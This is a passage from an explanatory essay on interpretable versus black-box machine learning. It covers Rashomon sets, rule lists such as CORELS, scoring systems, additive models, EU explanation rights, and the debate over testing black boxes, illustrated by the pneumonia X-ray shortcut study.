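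The second reason relies on two assumptions instead of random sampling. The first is that every good complex model has a simple neighbour whose outputs differ from its own by at most δ. The second is that the loss (the penalty for errors) is smooth, so this difference changes it by at most Kδ for some constant K. The simple neighbour of a good model is then nearly as good. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain many well-separated complex models and their neighbourhoods, it must also contain many simple ones.

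The proof is valid, but its assumption about neighbours already implies that the best complex model has a simple neighbour with a loss at most Kδ higher, even if the Rashomon set is small. The size of the set mainly affects how many simple alternatives there are.

A mathematically simple model that closely approximates a complex one may still be unreadable. Semenova and colleagues cite a result that a smooth function of d features can be approximated by dividing the input space into N boxes and giving one constant output in each. The error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), so with ten features, halving it takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many boxes. The proof also doesn't apply directly to the ordinary error rate, because that rate jumps when a prediction changes from right to wrong.

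Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check, so they suggest comparing the performance of several algorithms as an indirect test. On the data sets with larger Rashomon ratios, five standard algorithms, including logistic regression and random forests, had training results within about five percentage points of each other. If several algorithms perform similarly, a developer has some reason to look for an interpretable model. But this is a correlation observed on tabular data, and a difference of five points can matter in a hospital.

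### Noise as a reason for simplicity

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, try to explain why Rashomon sets are often large. Their answer is noise, meaning that the recorded features don't fully determine the outcome. Whether a released prisoner commits another crime may depend on whether a job turns up. They describe four steps from noise to simpler models:

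1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. Suppose a model is wrong about 10 per cent of cases and a fifth of the labels then flip at random. Its error rate rises to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26 per cent, and the variance of its errors rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
2. With more variable errors, results on the training data become a worse guide to results on new data.
3. Developers notice the gap when they validate the model, and choose a simpler family. In tests on four data sets, validation favoured shallower trees as noise increased.
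4. A larger share of the models in a simpler family is good, which suggests that even simpler good models may exist.

Noise also directly narrows the differences between models. If a share ρ of the labels flips at random, the difference between two models' error rates is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. When a fifth of the labels flip, a black box's advantage of five percentage points falls to three.

Semenova and colleagues proved the fourth step for decision trees under certain assumptions and observed it across 19 data sets for trees and linear models. They acknowledge that the general link between noise and the Rashomon set rests more on experiments than on proofs. The fourth step also concerns the share of models that are good, which can rise even if their number falls. Simpler models are not always readable. With more noise, validation also favoured boosted models with fewer trees, but such a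 model can still be a black box.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which Rudin co-wrote, accordingly presents this path as one theory of why the Rashomon effect occurs. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) limits her claim to fit that theory, writing that very sparse models perform about as well as black boxes on most tabular problems with noisy outcomes. She excludes problems such as recognising a chair in a photograph, where the input determines the answer, and says that complex neural networks dominate vision and language. She also counts generalized additive models and carefully optimised trees as simple, whereas Breiman, who thought accuracy required complexity, apparently had in mind linear models and the trees that 1980s algorithms could find.

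The Rashomon effect, in which many different models perform equally well, creates a further difficulty for post-hoc explanation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one of these models. Another training run could produce an equally accurate model in which the same feature has the opposite effect. This is also true of interpretable models, so readers shouldn't mistake their rules for facts about the world. Their advantage is that experts can compare several of them and choose one that makes sense to them.

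### When interpretability must cost accuracy

According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) analyse when restricting the choice to interpretable models lowers accuracy. They assume only that someone can sort the models in a family H into interpretable and uninterpretable ones, without defining interpretability themselves, and they call the interpretable group H_I.

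A trained model's error has two parts. The approximation error is the lowest error that any model in the family could achieve. The estimation error is the extra error that arises when limited training data lead the developer to choose a worse model. Restricting the choice from the full family H to its interpretable models, H_I, can't reduce the approximation error, since H contains every model in H_I. But it can reduce the estimation error, because a smaller family offers fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the data.

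The invented figures below assume that estimation error falls with the square root of the number of training examples, as in the standard bounds that Dziugaite and colleagues use.

| Training examples | Family | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | All models | 10% | 8% | 18% |
| 500 | Interpretable only | 13% | 2% | 15% |
| 50,000 | All models | 10% | 0.8% | 10.8% |
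| 50,000 | Interpretable only | 13% | 0.2% | 13.2% |

The interpretable model is more accurate with 500 examples, but the black box is more accurate with 50,000 because the estimation errors almost disappear. Interpretability therefore reduces accuracy when it raises the approximation error by more than it lowers the estimation error. With enough data, this happens whenever the best interpretable model is less accurate than the best model overall.

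The standard bounds describe the worst case, and a particular black box may do much better. Dziugaite and colleagues note that when a family of models contains a nearly perfect one, its estimation error can fall as 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so a complex family is penalized less for its size. This fits Rudin's exception for vision and language, where nearly perfect models are possible.

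The two theories are compatible. Semenova, Rudin and Parr give conditions under which the best interpretable model is almost as good as the best model overall, and Dziugaite and colleagues treat this as one possible case. Establishing how often it occurs in hospitals, courts or banks requires measurements.

Even when an accurate interpretable model exists, finding it may take too much computation. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule that outputs "yes" if at least one of three conditions holds, where each condition is a list of yes/no features that must all match. No efficient algorithm can always find an accurate rule of this form, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The same rule can be rewritten as a long list of requirements, each satisfied by any one of three features or their opposites. An efficient algorithm can learn that list if the data follow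 such a rule exactly. But with 20 features and their 20 opposites, it has to consider 40³, or 64,000, possible requirements, and the resulting list may be too long to read.

Rudin accepts that interpretable models are often hard to compute and need more expert time. But she argues that problems that are hard in the worst case may still be solvable in practice, and that for high-stakes decisions the extra work is worth doing to avoid a flawed model.

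### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin points to profit to explain why interpretable models are rare despite, in her view, performing well. A company can charge for a secret score, but few customers would pay for a three-rule model that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS. The company also doesn't suffer the consequences of an individual mistake. During California's 2018 wildfires, for example, Google displayed a private company's forecast of ideal air quality for outdoor activities when other measurements showed dangerous pollution.

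Companies sometimes defend keeping a model secret as a way to stop people from gaming it. Rudin replies that a well-designed model should reward real improvement, so that anyone who raises their credit score also becomes a better borrower. This works for a feature such as unpaid debt, but less well for spam filters, since a sender who knows which words to avoid can still send spam.

Rudin first proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Governments or charities could pay developers a lump sum for such models and publish them. It is hard to tell, however, whether an equally good model exists. A failed search may only mean that nobody searched hard enough, and regulators would have to decide how small a difference in accuracy counts as equal. Rudin also warns that applying the rule too broadly could discourage companies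 from useful work.

Rudin's second, weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would show buyers what they gain from the black box and make developers try interpretable methods. A seller would have a reason to build a poor interpretable model for comparison, although Rudin expects the risk of criticism to discourage this. Publishing the test data, where privacy allows, would let outsiders look for a better interpretable model.

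### What EU law requires

European law gives people rights to information about automated decisions but doesn't require interpretable models. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, and entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Rudin complained that it was unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

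An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled in case C-203/22 that the organisation responsible must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). A surrogate model that relies on different features from the original would probably not meet this requirement, even if it closely matched the original's scores.

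The Court of Justice of the European Union added that it could be appropriate to tell people how different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, so even the owner of an interpretable model may have to explain it in plain terms. A company that claims trade secrets must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

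Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, Article 86 covers cases in which an official consults a score before deciding. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

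Most of the Act's provisions, including Article 86, were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The earlier date is for listed uses such as credit scoring, which are the ones Article 86 covers. Article 86 is outside the chapter containing those duties, so lawyers could argue that it already applies. But it depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system, and people may find the right it grants hard to use before December 2027.

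## How accurate interpretable models are trained

Rudin expects accurate interpretable models to exist, but a court or hospital can use one only if somebody can find it. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe the search as minimising a model's average loss on the training data plus a penalty for being hard to read. Experts can add constraints, for example that predicted risk must never fall as blood pressure rises. The right penalty and search method depend on the type of model.

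### Searching for the best rule list

For rule lists and decision trees, the aim is to minimise

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × size

where size is the number of rules in a list or leaves in a tree. The setting λ is the price of complexity. If λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it lowers the training error by at least one percentage point. A three-rule list that misclassifies 30 per cent of cases scores 0.33, which beats a ten-rule list that misclassifies 25 per cent and scores 0.35.

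The standard tree algorithms, CART and C4.5, are greedy: they choose the split that looks best at each step and never revisit earlier choices. They can therefore miss a good tree. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two features is present, and all four combinations are equally common. Splitting on either feature alone leaves both halves evenly divided between "yes" and "no", so a greedy algorithm measures no gain from either split, even though a tree that tests one feature and then the other is always right.

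Rudin and colleagues compare two decision-tree algorithms on Monk 2, a classic benchmark data set. CART produced a tree with 16 leaves that classified 69.4 per cent of test cases correctly. GOSDT, which searches for the tree with the best balance of accuracy and size, found one with nine leaves that classified 73.2 per cent correctly. A developer who had tried only CART might have blamed the poor result on decision trees in general.

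CORELS, described in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017), does the same kind of search for rule lists. It starts from a set of candidate conditions, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male". The 122 conditions in the paper's main experiment on reoffending allow about 1.8 million three-rule lists and 25 billion five-rule lists. CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and proves that it can ignore most of the possible lists.

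The main proof uses the fact that the first matching rule decides a case, so later rules can't undo an earlier rule's mistakes. Suppose λ = 0.01 and the best list so far scores 0.33. If the first two rules of another list already misclassify 32 per cent of all cases, any list that begins with them must score at least 0.32 + 0.02 = 0.34. CORELS can discard all those lists at once, including 14,280 with four rules.

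Other proofs shrink the search further:

- Every rule in the best list must classify at least a share λ of the cases correctly. Otherwise, deleting the rule would save more in size than it cost in errors.
- The same rules in a different order cover the same people, so CORELS keeps only the order with the fewest mistakes. Angelino and colleagues could not solve most problems of a realistic size without this step.
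- If ten people have identical features and four of them reoffend, every possible list gets at least four of the ten wrong. CORELS can count such errors in advance.

When no candidates remain, the best list found is certain to be the best possible, but only for the training data and the conditions supplied. If those conditions include "aged 21 to 22" but not "aged 21 to 23", CORELS can't test whether the second would have worked better.

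### A three-rule model of reoffending

Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS on 6,907 of the Broward County records that ProPublica had collected for its study of COMPAS. The task was to predict who would face a new charge within two years. One of the resulting models reads in full:

| Step | If the person is | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aged 18–20 and male | New charge |
| 2 | Otherwise, aged 21–23 with 2–3 prior offences | New charge |
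| 3 | Otherwise, anyone with more than 3 prior offences | New charge |
| 4 | Anyone else | No new charge |

According to Rudin, this list and COMPAS have similar true and false positive rates in Broward County, meaning they flag about the same share of the people who go on to reoffend and about the same share of those who don't. Angelino and colleagues also found that such lists were as accurate as random forests on these data, so the lists don't look accurate only because COMPAS is a weak baseline.

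The list gives less information than the ten-point COMPAS score, since a judge can't use it to rank two defendants who both fall under step 4. But its simplicity lets anyone see its faults and object to them. For example, it gives a 19-year-old man with no record a worse prediction than a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences. Angelino and colleagues don't recommend using these particular lists, and warn that the lists ignore the difference in harm between the two kinds of mistake.

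The best list also depends somewhat on the data. Angelino and colleagues trained the model ten times, each time leaving out a different tenth of the records, with λ = 0.005. Most runs gave a three-rule list, but some added a fourth rule that flagged people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. The prediction for a 24-year-old with three prior offences therefore depended on which tenth was left out. With smaller values of λ, the lists grew longer and varied more.

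### Scoring systems

A scoring system adds up a few whole-number points, so people can use it without a computer. Officials have used such tables in criminal justice since at least 1928, when one gave points towards a parole violation for being a "recent immigrant". Doctors have written hundreds of them. RiskSLIM is an algorithm that learns the points from data. Rudin shows a table it produced for the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison:

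| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| At least 2 prior arrests | 1 |
| At least 5 prior arrests | 1 |
| Any prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18–24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none for violating a local ordinance, gets one point for the arrests and one for age. The total score of 2 corresponds to a 73.1 per cent risk of arrest. If the same person were 30, the score would be 1 and the risk 50 per cent. The risk is 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)), so each point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

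Rudin and colleagues explain why the obvious way to make such a table, fitting a logistic regression and rounding the weights, often fails. Weights of 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30 and 0.25 round to 5, 6, 0, 0 and 0, which drops every feature except the first two. But twenty features with weights of 0.3 can together matter as much as one with a weight of 6.

RiskSLIM instead searches among whole numbers from the start. Each feature's points must lie between −10 and 10, and the algorithm minimises

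(average logistic loss) + λ × (number of features with non-zero points)

The logistic loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the outcome that occurred, so confident mistakes have the largest loss. For the 22-year-old, the loss is 0.31 if an arrest follows and 1.31 if not.

With ten features there are 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion, possible tables. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) describes how RiskSLIM avoids checking them all. The average loss forms a bowl-shaped surface over the possible points, and a plane that touches the bowl at one place lies below it everywhere else. The algorithm replaces the bowl with a few such planes, solves this easier problem, adds a new plane at the solution and repeats. The true minimum is at least the easier problem's minimum and at most the value for the best table found so far, so the search can stop when these two values are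 close enough.

One of Rudin's medical collaborators had spent months adding, removing and rounding variables by hand before using RiskSLIM. Hospitals use 2HELPS2B, a score that RiskSLIM produced, to guide the treatment of patients in intensive care.

### Additive models and Explainable Boosting Machines

Points tables treat everyone over 40 alike. A generalized additive model can follow a risk that rises, levels off and rises again. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, write it, with some two-feature terms, as

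g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability, and for yes/no outcomes g turns it into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The constant β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface that a developer can draw as a heat map for a pair of features. In their model of deaths from pneumonia, the age curve adds −0.25 to the log-odds for patients under 50 and about 0.35 from age 85. If the other terms for a patient add up to −2.1, the predicted risk of death is 8.7 per cent at 45 and 14.8 per cent at 85.

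The Explainable Boosting Machine, or EBM, is a widely used way to learn these curves. It starts with flat curves and improves them in rounds. In each round, it goes through the features one at a time. For each feature, it fits one small tree to the remaining errors, using only that feature, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the feature's curve. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) describes the same procedure. Because each tree uses only one feature, the finished model is still a sum of separate curves, even if it contains thousands of trees.

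*InterpretML* (2019), which introduced the EBM software, explains that because the steps are small, the order of the features doesn't matter. Suppose two columns are identical and their joint effect is 1. If the algorithm took full steps, the first column would get all of the effect and the second none. If each step covers 1 per cent of the remaining error, the first gets 0.503 and the second 0.497.

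Once the curves are finished, the algorithm ranks every pair of features by how well the pair explains the remaining errors, then adds the best pairs. Caruana and colleagues had 46 features, which gave 1,035 possible pairs, and they kept ten based on validation. Their model therefore consisted of 56 graphs.

### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. On one data set, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a rule-learning program trained on the data had produced the strange rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death.

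The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger. The researchers could have corrected the neural network for asthma, but they rejected it because they could not know what else it had learned, for example about pregnant women, who might also have received extra care. They chose the less accurate logistic regression, where they could change the weight on asthma.

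Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with 14,199 patients and found they no longer had to give up accuracy for interpretability. Their additive model with pairs had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. It had learned the same link between asthma and low risk, which was plain from its asthma graph. Other graphs suspiciously showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients sought or received care sooner.

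A partial dependence curve for the neural network would probably have shown the asthma effect too. The additive model's advantage is that its 56 graphs are the whole model, so a doctor who checks them all misses nothing. The doctor can also delete the asthma term or redraw its curve. But deleting the term only makes asthma neutral. The data can't show how far to raise the curve, because they include few asthmatics who went without intensive care. Retraining without the asthma column could be worse, because related features such as wheezing might absorb part of the misleading effect.

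Whether the asthma term is a mistake depends on what the model is for. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called the unedited model good for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under the care patients actually get. It needs repair only before doctors use it to choose that care.

### Equally accurate curves that disagree

There are many ways to fit the curves of an additive model, and they can show different effects for the same feature. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared several on the Broward County data. One was a variant of the EBM that improves the most useful feature at each step, instead of taking the features in turn. It showed almost no effect of race on reoffending, while a model made of smooth curves, called splines, showed a strong one. With a third method, length of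 stay made no difference, but in the spline model risk rose steeply with it. The AUCs of the three were 0.745, 0.743 and 0.742.

The variant that ignored race favored using few features. If race is correlated with stronger features, such a model can leave race out and still capture most of its effect through them. This complicates Rudin's approach, which often treats a small number of features as a sign of readability. In one test, Angelino and colleagues allowed CORELS to use conditions that mentioned race, and no optimal list included them. The lists' predictions may still depend on race through other features.

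Using fewer features can also reduce accuracy for small groups. On census data about income, the variant's loss was 5 per cent higher than the ordinary EBM's overall but 19 per cent higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other". Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern for the only 31 Asian defendants in the Broward County data, but the difference was reversed for the 11 Native Americans.

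A smooth curve can hide a flaw in the data. In a set of intensive-care records, someone had filled in missing values of a lung measurement with the average, 332. Doctors seldom order that test for healthier patients, so the predicted risk of death should drop sharply at 332. The EBM's curve showed this drop, which would alert a careful reader to the problem. The spline couldn't bend that quickly, so its curve was distorted from 300 to 600. But the EBM can also show jumps that aren't real. When Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve for blood pressure, the EBM showed a jump at 225.

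Each curve still shows exactly how its own model uses length of stay, so a defendant can rely on it for that purpose. But a researcher studying whether length of stay affects reoffending should distrust any pattern that appears in only one kind of model.

### New additive models

Adding pairs of features makes additive models more accurate but harder to read. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the heat maps an EBM learns are often too jagged to check against expert knowledge. The EBM in Koike's comparison could add five pairs per feature, or up to 65 heat maps for a data set with 13 features. Koike's alternative adds up 15 terms, each a single smooth hill or valley over two features. In predicting hourly bicycle rentals, its typical error was 66 bicycles, compared with 100 for an EBM without pairs and 49 for one with them. On California house prices, it did slightly worse than the EBM without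 pairs.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) replaces heat maps with several curves for the same feature. In its bicycle example, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. An hour of 8 a.m. adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. The method, called CALM, trains a black box to find where such splits are needed, then fits the curves to the true outcomes and makes its predictions without the black box.

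Across 24 data sets, CALM was never clearly less accurate than an EBM without pairs. Where XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, beat that EBM, CALM typically closed about a third of the gap. An EBM with pairs was more accurate than CALM on 11 of the 24 data sets. In a small study, 25 people answered 54 per cent of questions about the bicycle model correctly using CALM's curves and 34 per cent using heat maps. Everyone saw the curves and heat maps in the same order, which may have affected the result.

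A black box can also help choose the pairs for an ordinary EBM. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, use TabPFN, a large neural network trained in advance on artificial tables. They fit it to a data set, use a post-hoc method to find which features it combines, and give those combinations to the EBM. They ranked six models by how accurately they predicted quantities on small data sets. The EBM's average rank was 2.3, better than XGBoost's 3.3 but behind TabPFN's 1.6. Ranks don't show how large the differences in accuracy were. Some of the combinations also involved three features, which no single heat map can display.

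These methods weaken the division between the first two camps by using post-hoc explanations of a black box to build an interpretable model. Errors in the explanations do less harm in this role, because the developer can measure the final model's accuracy directly.

### Computing time and meaningful features

The running time of an exact search depends more on the number of features than on the number of cases. CORELS handled over 560,000 training cases from New York police stops, but with only 28 candidate conditions. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues put the practical limit for optimal trees at thousands of cases and tens of yes/no features, solved in about ten minutes. RiskSLIM needed up to an hour for problems of that size, which is slow for an expert who wants to change a constraint and try again.

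Numerical features make this worse because they must be converted into yes/no questions before the search. Splitting age at every year from 18 to 80 turns one column into more than 60. Using fewer cut-offs speeds up the search but may reduce accuracy. EBMs avoid the problem by using a training method that doesn't guarantee finding the best model. Caruana and colleagues trained additive models on hundreds of thousands of patients with thousands of features.

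All these models also need features that people can understand. Rudin describes a project to predict electrical failures under New York's streets, using free-text repair notes and cable records going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. The larger gains came from reading the models, spotting errors in the data and building better features, and the most accurate final models were small. This is one researcher's account of her own project, but it shows why comparisons on a fixed data set can understate the value of a readable model.

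### Prototype networks for images

For images, where rules about single pixels would be unreadable, Rudin recommends neural networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of known examples. During training, these prototype networks pick out typical patches for each class, such as the head or feathers of a blue jay. Given a new photograph, they find the patches most similar to their prototypes, multiply each similarity by a weight and add up the results for each class. A network might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures.

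The network computes its answer from these comparisons, whereas a heat map is made afterwards. Rudin reports that prototype networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from, though harder to train. But a user can follow only the last part of the calculation. The layers that compute how similar two patches are remain an ordinary neural network, so a user can see that the network matched one throat to another but not whether the match was based on colour, texture or lighting.

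## The case for testing a black box instead of explaining it

A doctor who studies every graph of an additive model knows what it will predict, but not whether the predictions are right. The third camp thinks that only evidence that a classifier works can justify relying on it, and that neither explaining a classifier post hoc nor making it readable provides this evidence. The argument comes mostly from medicine, where doctors routinely use treatments that nobody fully understands.

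### London's comparison with drugs

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued for testing black boxes instead of explaining them, comparing them to drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without a settled explanation. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) accepts the comparison up to a point, reasoning that if reliability is enough to justify prescribing a drug, it seems enough to justify using a classifier.

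London thinks people expect experts to explain themselves because they are thinking of fields such as structural engineering, where engineers know most of the relevant causes and can explain why a bridge will stand. Medical knowledge is much patchier, and plausible theories have led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible, believing this made cancer less likely to return, until trials showed it didn't. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and vitamin A developed more lung cancer than those who didn't.

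Because an explanation can be convincing but wrong, London would put careful testing first. A less accurate model misses more diagnoses, so London calls a blanket preference for simple models a "lethal prejudice".

London also thinks a readable model can mislead. For example, a reader could mistake the link between asthma and survival in the pneumonia models for an effect of asthma itself. London proposes limiting each model to the decisions it has been tested for, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. A model tested only on predicting deaths under normal care would then not be approved for choosing which patients to send home.

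But the pneumonia case also shows that reading a model can reveal a danger without putting patients at risk. The researchers found the asthma rule that way, whereas a trial could have exposed the danger only by sending asthmatics home, and some of them might have died.

London's argument is no reason to choose a black box when an interpretable model is equally accurate. Rudin thinks such a model usually exists, so the two disagree largely about how often a hospital would have to give up accuracy to use an interpretable model.

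### False reassurance about single patients

In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that doctors can't use current explanation methods to judge whether to trust a prediction about a particular patient. If a heat map highlights part of a lung on a chest X-ray, the doctor still has to guess whether the network responded to signs of disease there, the outline of the heart or a texture left by the scanner. People tend to assume that it responded to what they would have looked for, so the doctor may become more confident without learning anything about whether the prediction is right. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore want thorough validation to come first, though they think explanations can help developers find faults.

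Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, discuss another argument for testing, that an explanation isn't a justification. Even a perfect account of how a model arrived at "pneumonia" doesn't show that the patient has pneumonia. They observe that this is true of explanations in general, so it applies to readable models too. They also reply that doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a judgement, and that post-hoc explanations can justify a decision when combined with other information, including how reliable the system is. This concedes a good deal to the third camp, because the justification then depends partly on reliability figures.

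Some evidence supports the worry about single patients. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a study that compared seven heat-map methods with human experts at locating signs of ten conditions on X-rays. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the study, concluded that the maps were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions", the news site The Decoder reported. But a map that marks the wrong place may still be a good explanation, because the network may have relied on that place.

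Recent medical reviews take a similar position, though the examples here are recommendations and regulators' demands rather than trial results. *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma* recommends that interpretability support prospective validation (testing on new patients as they arrive) but never replace it. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* reports that regulators increasingly want trials showing that explanation tools improve doctors' diagnoses.

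### Hinton's surgeon

In a 2020 post on Twitter, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked readers to imagine that they had cancer and could choose between a black-box AI surgeon with a 90 per cent cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80 per cent cure rate. He asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. *The AI doctor will see you now* quotes an earlier version from 2012, in which David Levy, an expert on chess computers, asked whether people would prefer a human doctor who is right 80 per cent of the time or a computer that is right 95 per cent of the time.

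By Hinton's numbers, banning the AI surgeon would mean ten fewer cures in every hundred patients. The human surgeon may not be able to explain much either. The University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* describes Hinton's example of a handwritten number, which people recognise without being able to explain how.

However, the example assumes that the overall cure rates apply to you. Suppose the AI surgeon cures 95 per cent of 90 patients with a common form of the cancer but only 45 per cent of ten patients with a rare form. Its overall cure rate is still 90 per cent. If the human surgeon cures 80 per cent of each group, patients with the rare form should choose the human. Testing could reveal this difference, but only if somebody thought to report results for each form separately.

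Hinton's choice also leaves out the option of using both. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals no longer needed to train new radiologists. In 2025, as The Decoder reported, he admitted that AI was making radiologists more efficient and accurate instead of replacing them. A radiologist who works with a classifier has to decide what to do when they disagree, and their overall success rates are a poor guide to which of them is right about a particular patient.

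### The X-ray network and the hospital

The cure rates in Hinton's example would have to come from tests, and a test can be badly wrong even on data the developers held back from training. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on held-out X-rays from both places and on X-rays from Indiana.

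| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The combined score is much higher than the score for either place because 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent of those from the NIH. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. In the combined data, nearly three quarters of these pairs consist of a Mount Sinai X-ray with pneumonia and an NIH X-ray without it. A model can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. Sorting the X-rays by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

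Zech and colleagues trained a second network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right about more than 99.9 per cent of X-rays from these two sources. Its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Covering the token would have done little to hide the source, because on average 36 of the 49 patches in an NIH image were each enough to identify it.

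These heat maps come from the network trained to recognise hospitals, so they don't prove that the pneumonia network used the token. Another experiment gives better evidence that the pneumonia network used the hospital somehow. The researchers trained networks on sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, in which 5 per cent of patients overall had pneumonia. They changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two sources.

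| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on held-out data from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the network scored higher on held-out data and lower in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but the gaps in the last two rows are too large to be due to chance.

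Training a network for a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100 per cent accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The emergency images were also stored in inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images.

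### Tests that would expose such shortcuts

The easiest remedy is to report results separately for each hospital, department and type of scanner. In this case, readers who saw the separate scores of 0.805 and 0.733 would have had reason not to rely on 0.931.

Developers also need to test on data from places that played no part in training. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* notes that they often test only on data from the same source as the training data. Performance can drop considerably on data from elsewhere. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* compared four kinds of network on public data and on data from a hospital in Hainan, China. The average F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was up to 0.19 lower on the Hainan data.

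Developers can't expose a shortcut by testing on data from many hospitals if the shortcut works in all of them. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show a tube. A network that had learned to detect tubes could score well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. To find this flaw, developers would have to test the network on X-rays taken before treatment.

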